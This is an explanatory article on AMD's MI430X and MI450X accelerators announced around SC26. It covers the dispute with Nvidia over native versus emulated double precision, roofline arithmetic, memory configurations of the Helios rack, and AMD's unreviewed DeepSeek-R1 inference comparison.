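# AMD's MI430X and MI450X accelerators at SC26, and the dispute over emulated double precision

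## What AMD announced, and why double precision matters

The AMD Instinct MI430X is an accelerator for scientific computing, due in 2027. An accelerator is a processor that works beside a computer's main processor and carries out many similar calculations at once. Most accelerators in supercomputers descend from graphics chips, and engineers still call them GPUs. AMD, an American chip designer, and its larger rival Nvidia sell them for artificial intelligence (AI) and for simulating physical systems, which is part of high-performance computing (HPC). Most simulation uses FP64, or double precision, a 64-bit number format accurate to about 16 decimal digits. AI runs largely on much shorter formats, some of only 8 or 4 bits. The MI430X has circuits built for FP64, so its double precision is called "native". Nvidia promotes emulated FP64 for part of the same work. In emulation, software combines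 many low-precision operations to produce results of about FP64 accuracy.

### The announcements of November 2026

On 12 November 2026 AMD gave technical details of the MI430X, which carries 432 GB of memory. It also introduced the MI450X, an AI accelerator with less memory than the existing MI455X, and reported that the MI455X had reached 21,333 tokens (word fragments) per second per chip in a test running the language model DeepSeek-R1. AMD's newsroom statement, as summarised in ServerNews' *AMD представила ускорители Instinct MI450X с уменьшенным объёмом памяти* (2026), presented the three as meeting different needs: simulation, large AI models and interactive AI services. All three belong to the MI400 series, which AMD launched on 23 July, according to Peddie's *AMD widens MI400 family for Helios* (2026). The two AI chips go into Helios, AMD's rack design that joins 72 accelerators into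 one system, while the MI430X goes into scientific machines. At the July launch AMD had already assigned the MI430X to high-performance computing (HPC) and "sovereign AI", meaning AI systems controlled by a state or national institution.

AMD measured the MI455X result in its own laboratory in October. It had no measurements for the MI430X, and instead derived that chip's performance figures from engineering models and preliminary targets for the silicon, according to Peddie (2026) in *AMD MI430X targets scientific computing and AI*. At a meeting of HPC users in Austin in May, AMD (2026) projected that the MI430X would deliver more than 200 TFLOPS of native FP64 (a TFLOPS is a trillion floating-point operations per second). heise online's *Back to basics* called this the first concrete value AMD had given and calculated that 5,000 such chips would make an exascale system, one that performs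 a billion billion operations per second. By July AMD was projecting 288 TFLOPS, a figure it repeated in November.

The details came out just before SC26, the 2026 edition of the main international supercomputing conference. It was scheduled for 15 to 20 November at McCormick Place in Chicago, with the exhibition open from the 17th to the 19th. AMD used the week to argue for native FP64. On 16 November, *Researchers ‘recognize that AI will never replace HPC,’ says AMD executive* (Roach, 2026) reported the executive's view that high-precision workloads would "exist for a very long time". A day later, *AMD touts the advantages of native FP64 for HPC* (Kampman, 2026) reported the company's direct criticism of emulation as a poor fit for many scientific workloads.

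That attack drew on a technical study by six AMD employees. In *FP64 Performance and the Limits of Ozaki Emulation on HPC Systems*, Świrydowicz, Malaya and colleagues (2026) estimated that emulation suits less than 10% of HPC. On 13 November, one day after AMD's announcement, Nvidia had reported that new emulation routines in cuBLAS, its linear algebra library, multiply matrices 3.9 to 5.5 times faster than the same chips' native FP64 circuits, at full FP64 accuracy (NVIDIA, 2026).

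### Why simulation uses FP64

A computer stores an FP64 number in a form of scientific notation, with one bit for the sign, 11 for the exponent and 52 for the digits. The format can represent only finitely many numbers, and the gaps between them widen as the numbers grow. After every operation, the processor rounds the result to the nearest number the format can represent.

Small rounding errors can add up over a long calculation, which can contain billions of roundings. Suppose a program adds 0.1 to a running total ten million times, so that the exact answer is 1,000,000. In FP32, the 32-bit format with about seven decimal digits, the program ends at 1,087,937, almost 9% too high. Most of the excess arises after the total passes 524,288, where neighbouring FP32 numbers are 0.0625 apart and rounding the total makes each step add 0.125 instead of 0.1. Between 131,072 and 524,288, each step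 adds only 0.09375, but this offsets only part of the later excess. In FP64, the same program's error is less than 0.001.

Simulations can have the same problem because they advance in steps, and each step starts from the rounded results of the one before. An AMD white paper on precision gives the example of climate models, which couple oceans and atmosphere over long spans of simulated time, need quintillions of calculations, and can drift into wrong predictions as small errors accumulate. The description is fair but incomplete, since a simulation need not do all of its work in FP64, and AMD sells FP64 hardware. Nvidia reports that in one of its own tests, a quantum-chemistry calculation, emulation made the whole program twice as fast on its newest system when every step kept FP64 accuracy, and five times as fast when the program used lower precision for the steps that tolerate it.

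Neural networks tolerate far more rounding. Training adjusts a network's weights, its internal numbers, until the outputs fit a large body of noisy examples, and no single weight has an exact correct value. Developers can therefore run a trained network with weights in FP4, a four-bit format with only 16 possible patterns.

AMD also argues that FP64 matters for AI. In a May post, it wrote that many future models will learn from data generated by simulations in fields such as climate, materials and nuclear engineering, and that a model trained on numerically unstable data will inherit the flaws. This is plausible where the simulation is unstable at lower precision, but the post gives no example of a simulation's precision changing the quality of the trained model.

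### Vector and matrix arithmetic

An accelerator does FP64 arithmetic in two ways, and the difference matters throughout the dispute. In vector arithmetic, one instruction applies the same operation to each entry of a list. For example, it might multiply every temperature by a constant, then add the matching entry of a second list. Each entry needs its own inputs. In matrix arithmetic, one instruction multiplies two small blocks of numbers and uses each input in many products. According to Świrydowicz and colleagues, one such instruction on AMD's current MI355X multiplies a 16×4 block by a 4×16 block. It does 1,024 multiplications, each with an addition, from only 128 input numbers. A vector unit would need 2,048 inputs to do 1,024 unrelated multiplications.

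Programs use the matrix circuits mostly through one operation, general matrix multiplication (GEMM). It computes C = AB + D from matrices A, B and, optionally, D. DGEMM is GEMM in FP64. Much of a simulation's work consists of other operations. A fluid code may update each cell of a grid from its neighbours (a stencil), add up a quantity over the whole grid (a reduction), or multiply by a matrix that is mostly zeros (a sparse matrix). Emulation like Nvidia's in cuBLAS replaces GEMM and leaves these other operations to the native circuits.

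The table gives peak native FP64 rates, which are upper limits set by a chip's design. Real programs fall short of them. The figures for the B200, B300, MI355X and MI455X are those that Świrydowicz and colleagues use. The last row and the vector label on Rubin's rate come from the MI430X product page, where AMD compares the chip with Rubin.

| Accelerator | Native FP64, TFLOPS | Type of arithmetic | Status of the figure |
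|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B200 | about 40 | matrix | specification |
| Nvidia B300 | about 1.3 | matrix | specification |
| Nvidia Rubin | 33 | vector | preliminary specification |
| AMD MI355X | 78.6 | matrix | specification |
| AMD MI455X | about 5 | not stated | specification |
| AMD MI430X | 288 | vector | projection |

The rows mix vector and matrix rates, so small differences between them mean little, but the large ones are real. Native FP64 throughput fell about thirtyfold from Nvidia's B200 to its B300, two versions of the same generation. In AMD's AI line, it fell about sixteenfold from the MI355X to the MI455X. The MI430X is AMD's exception to this decline.

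The reason is that the same silicon can do far more arithmetic at lower precision. To multiply two FP64 numbers, a circuit must combine the 53 significant bits of each (52 stored and one implied), which takes 2,809 one-bit products. The common FP8 format has four significant bits, so it needs only 16. Adders, wiring and exponents complicate the comparison, but a designer can still fit many low-precision multipliers into the area of one FP64 multiplier. Each FP8 number also takes an eighth of the memory. The B200's peak FP8 rate is 112.5 times its FP64 rate, according to figures listed by Świrydowicz and colleagues. Area used for FP64 is nearly wasted for customers who train or run neural networks, and those customers now shape the design of the largest chips.

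### When the arithmetic rate limits a program

Whether a scientific user loses anything by this depends on a second limit, memory bandwidth, which is the amount of data that can move between memory and the processor each second. Large accelerators keep their data in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips mounted beside the processor; the current generation is HBM4. Rubin's memory bandwidth is 22 TB/s and the MI430X's is up to 23.3 TB/s, according to AMD, so the two are nearly equal.

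A program's arithmetic intensity is the number of operations it performs for each byte it moves to or from memory. Engineers combine it with the two hardware limits in a simple model, the roofline:

attainable speed = the smaller of (peak arithmetic speed) and (memory bandwidth × arithmetic intensity)

The vector operation described above multiplies each entry of one list by a constant and adds the corresponding entry of another, which takes two operations per entry. For each entry, the processor reads two FP64 numbers and writes one, at 8 bytes each, so it moves 24 bytes. The intensity is therefore 2/24, or about 0.08 operations per byte. The roofline limit is 22 TB/s × 2/24, or about 1.8 TFLOPS, on Rubin and about 1.9 TFLOPS on the MI430X. The MI430X's far larger FP64 capacity gives the user almost no benefit here, since more than 99% of it would sit idle waiting for data.

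GEMM is at the other end of the scale. Multiplying two square matrices of n rows takes about 2n³ operations on 3n² numbers, counting the inputs and the result. If each number crosses the memory connection only once, the intensity is n/12 operations per byte, or about 341 for matrices of 4,096 rows. Speed then depends on the arithmetic rate and hardly at all on memory bandwidth, so large matrix products are the natural place to use faster low-precision circuits.

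For code that is not GEMM, the choice of chip matters most in the region between the two. The ridge point is the intensity at which the limit changes from bandwidth to arithmetic, and it equals peak arithmetic speed divided by bandwidth. Świrydowicz and colleagues calculate about 1.5 operations per byte for Rubin and 0.21 for the MI455X. The same division gives about 12.4 for the MI430X, if AMD meets its projection. A program that performs five operations per byte could reach at most 33 TFLOPS on Rubin, where arithmetic limits it, and about 116 on the MI430X, where bandwidth limits it. AMD advertises an advantage of 8.7 times over Rubin in native FP64. By the roofline model, a program limited only by HBM bandwidth and arithmetic gets that full advantage only above 12.4 operations per byte. Below 1.5, it gains about 6%, which is the difference in bandwidth.

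Whether memory or arithmetic limits an HPC program's speed depends on both the program and the chip. Świrydowicz and colleagues make this point in reply to a common defence of chips with little FP64, that most HPC programs are limited by memory anyway. They agree that this is often correct for today's accelerators, but if a designer cuts the FP64 rate far enough, a program that was limited by memory becomes limited by arithmetic. This follows directly from the roofline formula and does not depend on any measurement by AMD. Only measurement can show how many real programs are affected and how much of their work consists of large matrix products. AMD and NVIDIA give opposite descriptions of that share. NVIDIA writes that many simulations spend most of their running time in dense high-precision GEMM.

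AMD argues that most double-precision work in science lies outside large matrix products, and that supercomputers for simulation therefore need accelerators with a high native FP64 rate. Nvidia says matrix products dominate many important simulations, and that emulation on low-precision circuits computes them with full FP64 accuracy at several times its chips' native FP64 speed.

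## The MI430X: specifications and AMD's performance projections

The MI430X has the same memory capacity, memory bandwidth and number of processing blocks as AMD's main AI chip, the MI455X, but its blocks are faster at FP64 and slower at FP4. AMD's product page lists up to 288 TFLOPS of FP64 and up to 9.2 PFLOPS of FP4 for the MI430X (a PFLOPS is 1,000 TFLOPS). The MI455X has about 5 TFLOPS of FP64 and 40 PFLOPS of FP4. The MI430X therefore has about 58 times the FP64 rate of the MI455X and less than a quarter of its FP4 rate.

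| | MI430X | MI455X |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | CDNA 5 | CDNA 5 |
| Workgroup processors | 256 | 256 |
| Peak FP64 | 288 TFLOPS (projection) | about 5 TFLOPS |
| Peak FP4 | 9.2 PFLOPS | 40.26 PFLOPS |
| Memory | 432 GB of HBM4 | 432 GB of HBM4 |
| Peak memory bandwidth | 23.3 TB/s | 23.3 TB/s |
| AMD's schedule in July 2026 | shipping in first half of 2027 | in production |

### How AMD made the trade

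CDNA 5 is AMD's current architecture for data-centre accelerators. Its basic block, the workgroup processor, joins two of the compute units of earlier AMD chips so that they share local memory, cache and instruction schedulers (xpu.pub, 2026). It corresponds to the streaming multiprocessor in an Nvidia chip. The hardware runs a program's threads in groups of 32 that carry out the same instruction together (Wave32), whereas the previous generation used groups of 64. When threads in one group take different branches of a program, the group has to work through each branch in turn, so smaller groups tend to waste less time. Such branching occurs in simulations wherever some cells follow special rules, for example at the edge of a grid.

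A chip's peak rate is its number of blocks multiplied by the operations each block can do per clock cycle and by the clock frequency. *AMD's Instinct MI455X* (Cozma, Nockert and Nintonito, 2026) gives that chip a maximum clock of 2.4 GHz. Each of its 256 blocks does up to 512 FP32 or 65,536 FP4 operations per cycle, so its peak rates are 315 TFLOPS in FP32 and 40.3 PFLOPS in FP4.

Working backwards with the same arithmetic suggests what AMD changed in the MI430X. At 2.2 GHz, 512 FP64 operations per block per cycle would give 288.4 TFLOPS, and 16,384 FP4 operations would give 9.23 PFLOPS, both of which match AMD's rounded figures. The clock is inferred from those figures. If it is right, each MI430X block does FP64 as fast per cycle as an MI455X block does FP32, and does FP4 at a quarter of the MI455X's rate. The MI455X's 5 TFLOPS of FP64 corresponds to only about eight operations per block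 per cycle.

A change of this size needs a different chip. heise online reported in May that AMD must produce separate compute dies for the MI430X, with processing units and data paths designed for 64-bit values, and that the chip has fewer AI units than the MI455X. Nockert's *Scrying the AMD GFX1250 LLVM Tea Leaves* (2026) found that LLVM, an open-source toolkit for building compilers, lists the MI455X and MI430X under separate codenames, GFX1250 and GFX1251, which is consistent with heise's report. AMD is therefore paying for extra dies to serve a smaller market. The MI455X has an earlier shipping date, which TechRadar's *AMD says the MI430X is the fastest FP64 GPU ever built* attributed to demand from AI data centres.

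### Whether 288 TFLOPS covers matrix work

AMD advertises the 288 TFLOPS simply as FP64. It specifies in the product page's footnotes that this is the vector rate, and it lists no separate rate for matrix instructions. The two rates can differ. AMD's data sheet for the MI300A, the chip in the El Capitan supercomputer, lists 61.3 TFLOPS for vector FP64 and 122.6 for matrix FP64. On the newer MI355X, both rates are 78.6.

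The MI430X seems more likely to have equal vector and matrix FP64 rates than a doubled matrix rate. The MI455X has a single FP32 peak for both, according to Cozma and colleagues. AMD would also probably have advertised a matrix rate of 576 TFLOPS, since it would have been the company's best number to compare with emulated matrix multiplication. But AMD has projected only a vector rate, so 288 TFLOPS for matrix multiplication is a reasonable assumption rather than a published figure. The missing matrix rate does not weaken AMD's main argument, because the vector rate is the relevant one for stencils, reductions and most other work outside GEMM.

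### How the published figures moved

AMD published its first figures for the MI430X on 19 November 2025, listing 432 GB of HBM4 and 19.6 TB/s of bandwidth (AMD, 2025). It also promised "true hardware-based FP64 precision" but gave no rate. In May 2026, AMD described its projection of more than 200 TFLOPS as more than six times the FP64 performance of Nvidia's Rubin. Reports that month still gave the bandwidth as 19.6 TB/s. At the July launch, the figures were 288 TFLOPS and 23.3 TB/s.

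The bandwidth rose by 19% while the capacity stayed the same, which suggests faster signalling. Each HBM4 stack has a 2,048-bit data connection, and the MI455X has 12 stacks. If the MI430X also has 12, as heise online presumed, each of its 24,576 data lines must carry about 6.4 gigabits per second to reach 19.6 TB/s, and about 7.6 to reach 23.3 TB/s.

The FP64 revision is harder to interpret because "more than 200" TFLOPS was a minimum, and AMD may already have had a number near 288 in mind. At 512 operations per block per cycle, a peak of 200 TFLOPS would need a clock of only about 1.5 GHz, far below the MI455X's 2.4 GHz. AMD's caution in May explains the jump at least as well as a late improvement in the chip. AMD's (2026) launch statement gave only one performance figure for the whole MI400 series, as TechRadar pointed out, and it was the 288 TFLOPS.

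In May, heise online considered first deliveries in the second half of 2026 realistic, but in the slides for its July keynote, AMD (2026) scheduled shipping for the first half of 2027.

### Four GPUs in a node

AMD's proposed node, one computer within a larger machine, pairs a sixth-generation EPYC processor with four MI430Xs. According to Peddie, AMD's Infinity Fabric links each GPU to the other three without a switch. Each GPU can send up to 384 GB/s to the other three combined. The four GPUs can therefore send 1,536 GB/s, or about 12.3 terabits per second, which is the aggregate AMD quotes. This total counts each transfer once, at the GPU that sends it.

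This layout suits simulations that divide a physical region among several GPUs. Each GPU updates the cells in its own block, but a cell at the edge of a block depends on neighbours that another GPU holds. So after each time step, the GPUs send each other copies of their outermost layers of cells, which is called a halo exchange.

A cubic block of 1,000 cells on each side, with one FP64 number per cell, occupies 8 GB, and each face occupies 8 MB. If a GPU's three links share the 384 GB/s equally, each carries 128 GB/s, and sending one face takes about 63 microseconds. Reading the whole block once from the GPU's own memory takes about 343 microseconds at peak bandwidth. A well-written program can hide the exchange time by updating the interior cells, which need no data from outside the block, during the transfer.

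Larger blocks further reduce the data exchanged per cell, because doubling the side of a cube multiplies its cells by eight but the cells on each face by only four. More memory allows larger blocks. *Execution-Centric Characterization of FP8 Matrix Cores, Asynchronous Execution, and Structured Sparsity* (2026) gives the MI300A's memory as 128 GB, which its 24 CPU cores share with six GPU dies. The MI430X's 432 GB can hold a cube with sides 1.5 times as long, which reduces the halo data per cell by a third.

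Other messages are tiny. To find a simulation's total energy, for instance, each GPU adds up the energy in its own cells and sends a single number. Bandwidth hardly matters for such a reduction, but the delay of each message does, and a direct link avoids the delay a switch adds. These delays can accumulate in programs that perform reductions at every step.

The mesh does not scale far. Linking every GPU directly to every other takes six links for four GPUs but 2,556 for 72. Simulations on the largest machines span thousands of nodes, and traffic between nodes has to use the machine's general network instead of the mesh. The MI430X also changes things within a node for MI300A programmers, because it is separate from the CPU, while the MI300A combines CPU and GPU cores in one package with one memory. Peddie reports that AMD expects developers to carry over their experience and shared-memory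 methods. However, data in the EPYC processor's own memory must now cross a link to reach the GPU.

### Projected gains over the MI300A

AMD projects that the MI430X will run four scientific computing benchmarks 3.96 to 5.57 times as fast as the MI300A. One is High Performance Linpack (HPL), which solves a large dense system of linear equations and determines the ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers. Another, BabelStream, measures memory bandwidth by doing simple operations on long lists of numbers. The other two cover mixed-precision processing and communication-sensitive work. Each projection compares AMD's modelled result for the MI430X with its measured result for the MI300A.

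The published peaks offer a first check. The MI300A's rates below come from AMD's data sheet.

| | MI300A | MI430X | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vector FP64 | 61.3 TFLOPS | 288 TFLOPS (projection) | 4.7 |
| Matrix FP64 | 122.6 TFLOPS | 288 TFLOPS, if equal to the vector rate | 2.3 |
| Memory bandwidth | 5.3 TB/s | 23.3 TB/s | 4.4 |
| Memory capacity | 128 GB | 432 GB | 3.4 |

The ratios for vector arithmetic and bandwidth both fall within AMD's range, so they can explain most of the projected improvement. The highest projected gain, 5.57 times, exceeds every ratio in the table. Either AMD assumes that the new chip will reach a larger fraction of its peak performance on that benchmark than the old one does, or the benchmark depends on something else, such as low-precision arithmetic.

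Peddie calculates that the BabelStream projection is about 86% of the MI430X's peak bandwidth, or about 20 TB/s. In July, AMD reported measuring 20 TB/s on the MI455X, which has the same peak bandwidth, during a memory-heavy step of running a language model. That is good reason to believe this projection, although the measurement used a different program and FP8 data.

The HPL projection is about 66% of peak FP64, or 190 TFLOPS. Dividing that by AMD's range of gains implies that the MI300A scored between 34 and 48 TFLOPS. El Capitan's HPL score provides an independent check on this baseline. Its roughly 44,500 MI300As reached 1.8 exaflops (1.8 million TFLOPS), or about 40 TFLOPS each. Compared with that, 190 TFLOPS would be a gain of 4.7 times, the same as the ratio of the vector peaks. The true gain on a small system may be somewhat lower, since El Capitan's score includes time lost to communication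 across the whole machine.

Although HPL spends most of its time in DGEMM, the MI430X's projected score of 190 TFLOPS is consistent with a matrix rate of either 288 or 576 TFLOPS. It is 66% of the first and 33% of the second. The lower percentage is plausible because El Capitan's score is also about 33% of the MI300A's matrix peak.

On older chips, the share of peak speed reached in DGEMM tests has varied widely. *Capability Gain from ISA to Shared Execution on AMD MI300A and MI250X* (2026) reports 69.4 TFLOPS on the MI300A, which is 57% of its matrix peak. On the MI355X, Świrydowicz and colleagues measured at most 69.1 TFLOPS, or 88% of peak. The two chips were almost equally fast, although the MI300A's peak is more than 50% higher. If the MI430X's matrix peak is 288 TFLOPS, it would deliver about 164 TFLOPS at 57% of peak and 253 TFLOPS at 88%.

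Part of the variation comes from software and problem size. The MI300A reached its 69.4 TFLOPS with rocBLAS, one of AMD's linear algebra libraries, but 16.3 with hipBLASLt, another AMD library. The MI355X reached 38.3 TFLOPS on matrices of 1,024 rows, less than half of its peak, because multiplying such small matrices leaves much of the hardware idle.

The MI430X's attainable peak also depends on its clock speed. *Capability Gain from ISA to Shared Execution on AMD MI300A and MI250X* timed individual matrix instructions on the MI300A and, after adjusting for the measured clock, matched AMD's data sheet to within 0.02%. AMD's per-cycle figures were therefore accurate, and any shortfall at this level came from a clock below its rated maximum. This is encouraging for the MI430X's design, but the chip could still fall short of its headline number. If it ran at 2.0 GHz instead of 2.2 under heavy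 FP64 load, its attainable peak would drop from 288 to 262 TFLOPS.

### The claim of 8.7 times Vera Rubin

Vera Rubin is Nvidia's platform of Vera CPUs and Rubin GPUs. AMD's advertised lead of 8.7 times compares one MI430X with one Rubin GPU, at 288 and 33 TFLOPS. AMD's footnotes say that it estimated peak theoretical vector FP64 performance for both chips, using its own engineering projections from July 2026, and that results may change when the products reach the market. The keynote slide showed the 8.7 figure without the word "vector". In May, AMD claimed a lead of "more than six times" using the same calculation, but with 200 TFLOPS for the MI430X. The claimed lead grew because AMD raised that figure to 288.

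Nvidia rates Rubin at 200 TFLOPS for emulated FP64 matrix multiplication. If the MI430X's matrix rate is also 288 TFLOPS, AMD's lead in that operation shrinks to 1.4 times on paper. For code outside matrix multiplication, the 8.7-to-1 ratio of peak rates is a fair comparison of arithmetic capacity, though memory bandwidth limits how much of that capacity a program can use. The ratio also doesn't account for electricity or price, and a supercomputer centre has a fixed budget for both.

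AMD's claims of a 50% lead in memory capacity (432 GB against 288 GB) and a small lead in bandwidth are better supported, because they come from the two companies' published specifications. The extra capacity could matter more to some users than arithmetic speed, since a simulation that fits on fewer GPUs has less data to exchange between them.

### How to test the projections

The projected peaks are upper limits. Predicting a program's actual performance requires further assumptions about the sustained clock, the libraries and the network. AMD makes such assumptions for its four benchmarks, and they are plausible for HPL and BabelStream, but the results cannot be assumed to apply to a climate model or a combustion code.

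Świrydowicz and colleagues plan to check their roofline projections on the MI430X when it becomes available in 2027, and to compare native FP64 with emulation on the same chip. AMD's projections of about 20 TB/s on BabelStream and 190 TFLOPS per GPU on HPL will also be easy to test then. A large DGEMM would be the most informative single measurement, because a native result above 288 TFLOPS would mean the matrix circuits are faster than the vector rate AMD has advertised.

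## The MI450X and Helios racks: specifications and a measured inference result

The MI450X is an AI accelerator with 288 GB of HBM4 in eight stacks, while the MI455X has 432 GB in twelve. According to Peddie, the two chips have the same core compute, peak memory bandwidth and network links, so a model that fits in 288 GB can run on either. Neither chip can replace the MI430X in simulation, and Peddie describes the MI450X's FP64 as a token capability.

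The MI450X has 288 GB of memory, the same as Nvidia's Rubin, while the MI455X has 50% more. The MI450X's memory advantage over Rubin is about 6% more bandwidth.

| | MI450X | MI455X | Nvidia Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 288 GB | 432 GB | 288 GB |
| HBM4 stacks | 8 | 12 | 8 |
| Peak memory bandwidth | 23.3 TB/s | 23.3 TB/s | 22 TB/s |
| Bandwidth per stack | 2.9 TB/s | 1.9 TB/s | 2.75 TB/s |
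| Speed of each data line | 11.4 Gb/s | 7.6 Gb/s | 10.7 Gb/s |
| Memory in a rack of 72 | 20.7 TB | 31.1 TB | 20.7 TB |

### Earlier uses of the name

AMD launched the MI400 series in July 2026 with two chips, the MI455X and the MI430X. Before then, "MI450" usually meant AMD's main AI chip or its whole AI line. In 2025, Tom's Hardware reported that Oracle would install some 50,000 "MI450" GPUs in Helios racks with 31 TB of memory each. That is about 430 GB per GPU, so these were the chips AMD now sells as the MI455X. TweakTown's *AMD's confirms Instinct MI400 series AI GPUs drop in 2026* also used "MI450 series" for parts with 432 GB. Some press reports called the 432 GB chip the "MI450X", so an article from before November 2026 that mentions either name is almost certainly not about the 288 GB part.

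### How eight stacks match twelve

With eight stacks, the MI450X has 16,384 data lines instead of the MI455X's 24,576. To reach the same bandwidth, each line must run 1.5 times as fast, at about 11.4 Gb/s.

This is within the limits of current memory. ServeTheHome's *AMD Instinct MI455X Deep Dive* gives HBM4's maximum as 13 Gb/s per line, or 3.3 TB/s per stack, and puts Rubin's eight stacks at about 10.7 Gb/s per line. The MI450X would therefore run its memory at 88% of the maximum, about 6% faster than Rubin. AMD took the opposite approach with the MI455X, which uses many lines that each run slightly slower than those of the older MI355X.

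A 36 GB stack contains twelve memory dies, so the MI450X needs 96 dies instead of 144, and AMD has a third fewer lines to route through the package. But the memory has to run much faster, and manufacturers may charge more for faster stacks, so the saving on memory could be less than a third.

### The Helios rack

Helios holds 72 GPUs in 18 trays of four, with one EPYC processor per tray. AMD describes it as a reference design that other companies use to build and sell their own systems. It follows Open Rack Wide, a double-width rack standard that Meta submitted to the Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares data-centre hardware designs.

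The GPUs in a rack exchange data over the scale-up network. Each MI455X has 36 links, and each link carries 400 gigabits per second in each direction. A GPU can therefore send 1.8 TB/s while receiving another 1.8 TB/s, and AMD advertises the total of 3.6 TB/s. The sending rate alone is almost five times the 384 GB/s that an MI430X can send to the other GPUs in its node.

The links run to six trays of switches, and data passes through one switch between any two GPUs. Because traffic is uneven, the switches are useful: they let a GPU send its full 1.8 TB/s to another when that GPU is free to receive it. Each of the 36 links has two lanes, so AMD could in principle have wired one lane directly to each of the 71 other GPUs, but each pair would then have had only 25 GB/s between them.

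This helps most with mixture-of-experts models, a design that many large language models now use. These models contain many sub-networks, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token. Operators spread the experts over many GPUs. In each layer of experts, the system sends a token's intermediate values to the GPUs that hold its chosen experts, then collects the results. AMD's previous chip, the MI355X, did this at full speed only among eight GPUs, and larger groups had to use a slower network. Even in Helios, a GPU reads its own memory about 13 times as fast as it can receive data from the others, so software still has to keep most data local.

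A separate scale-out network connects the racks. It gives each GPU 600 GB/s of bandwidth, again counting both directions, or about 43 TB/s per rack. AMD puts the scale-up total at 260 TB/s, about six times as much.

A rack with MI455Xs has 31.1 TB of memory, about 1.68 PB/s of memory bandwidth (a petabyte is 1,000 terabytes) and a peak of 2.9 exaflops in FP4. A rack with MI450Xs has the same bandwidth and peak FP4 performance but 20.7 TB of memory. TBR's *AMD Enters the Execution Phase of its Full-stack AI Strategy* gives the same memory capacity for Nvidia's 72-GPU rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72.

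### What fits in 288 GB and 432 GB

A GPU that runs a language model needs memory mainly for the model's parameters, or weights, and for the stored context, usually called the KV cache. The KV cache holds intermediate results for every token in a conversation so that the GPU doesn't have to recompute them each time it produces a new token. The parameters take the same space however many people use the model, but the KV cache grows with every user and every token.

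A 4-bit parameter takes half a byte, so 288 GB could hold 576 billion of them and 432 GB could hold 864 billion. The practical limits are 542 billion and 813 billion, because the MXFP4 format also stores an 8-bit scale factor for each block of 32 numbers, which raises the average to 4.25 bits per parameter. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Vera Rubin Completes DeepSeek-V3 Training Benchmark in 4.14 Minutes* (2026) gives DeepSeek-V3's size as 671 billion parameters. At 4.25 bits each, they would need 356 GB, which would fit on one MI455X but not on one MI450X.

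Meta's Llama 3.1 405B fits on both chips and shows how the difference in memory affects users. At 4.25 bits per parameter, the model takes about 215 GB, which leaves 73 GB on an MI450X and 217 GB on an MI455X. The MI455X has 50% more memory but about three times as much room for context. For each token, the model stores 2,048 numbers in each of its 126 layers. At one byte per number, that is about 258 kB per token, so a conversation of 100,000 tokens takes 25.8 GB.

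Contexts this long are now common for AI agents, which carry a growing history from step to step. NVIDIA (2026) reports that in 230 agent sessions from a new benchmark, the median context grew from about 30,000 tokens at the first response to about 200,000 by the 300th.

Operators can also let several GPUs share one copy of the parameters, which frees memory on each. The table shows how many 100,000-token conversations would then fit, ignoring the working memory that real software needs.

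| GPUs sharing one copy of the model | MI450X | MI455X | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 8 | 4.0 |
| 2 | 13 | 25 | 1.9 |
| 72 | about 800 | about 1,200 | 1.5 |

The MI450X's disadvantage shrinks quickly as more GPUs share a copy of the model. Sharing adds traffic between GPUs, but the MI450X has the same fast links as the MI455X. An operator serving short conversations or a small model may never fill the MI450X's 288 GB, and would gain little from the MI455X.

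### The DeepSeek-R1 measurement

AMD obtained its October result of 21,333 tokens per second per GPU by running DeepSeek-R1 on MI455Xs in a Helios system. At that rate, a full rack would produce about 1.5 million tokens per second. AMD followed the Offline scenario of MLPerf Inference, a benchmark suite for running trained models, which the industry consortium MLCommons manages. It compared its result with Nvidia's published result for Vera Rubin NVL72 in version 6.1 of the suite and claimed a lead of up to 30%, which would put Nvidia's figure at roughly 16,400 tokens per second per GPU.

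Nvidia submitted its result to MLCommons, but AMD did not submit its own, so AMD's result has not gone through the consortium's review. Peddie advises buyers to check the precision settings, system configurations and software versions on both sides before relying on the comparison.

AMD also tested later than Nvidia. MLCommons had published the v6.1 results by mid-September, and that round was the first to include Vera Rubin, according to the headline of Schilling's *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026). A chip's first results seldom show what it can do with mature software. HardverFokusz.hu's *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026) reports that software improvements had given Nvidia performance gains of up to 1.6 times since v6.0. A gain of half that size on Vera Rubin would erase AMD's lead.

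The hardware specifications alone do not explain the 30% lead, since the MI455X's lead in memory bandwidth is only 6%. *AMD Helios Reaches Parity with Vera Rubin NVL72* (Burke, 2026) reports that AMD also claims 15% more FP4 arithmetic per GPU, but *AMD's Helios beats Nvidia on memory at rack level and on compute* (TechRadar) points out that Nvidia's published FP4 figure for a whole rack is higher than AMD's. The rest of the lead could come from better software or from the extra memory, which lets a GPU work on more requests at once.

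Another possibility is that the Nvidia system was slower than its specification. In November, AMD claimed up to 20% more memory bandwidth than the Vera Rubin configuration it used for comparison, but in July it had claimed 6%. A 20% lead would imply that the Nvidia GPUs had about 19.4 TB/s instead of the specified 22. If Nvidia's entry ran at that speed, AMD's advantage would be smaller against Rubin GPUs with the full 22 TB/s.

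### Throughput and response time

In the Offline scenario, the system has all the requests from the start and can process them in any order. The score is the total number of tokens per second. This scenario suits jobs where no user is waiting for an answer, such as summarising a large archive overnight.

Offline scoring also favours very large batches. To produce the next token, a GPU must read the parameters it needs from memory, and one read can serve every request in the batch. Adding requests therefore raises total output until arithmetic, memory or communication sets a limit. But each step takes longer, so each request advances more slowly. A GPU that produces 21,333 tokens per second gets the same Offline score whether it serves 200 requests at about 107 tokens per second each or 2,000 at about 11. If DeepSeek-R1 takes 4,000 tokens to write out its reasoning and then its answer, the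 user would wait about 37 seconds in the first case and more than six minutes in the second.

MLPerf has other scenarios for interactive use. Principled Technologies describes Server as representing real-time services such as chatbots, and Interactive as having stricter limits on delay. Such limits can greatly reduce throughput. In a 2025 round, Nvidia's GB300 produced 5,842 tokens per second per GPU on DeepSeek-R1 in Offline but 2,907 in Server, according to Wccftech's *MLPerf v5.1 AI Inference Benchmark Showdown*. AMD's chip would presumably be slower under a deadline too, but its Offline score isn't enough to estimate by how much. A system that is 30% faster in Offline could have a larger lead in Server, or could be slower than its competitor.

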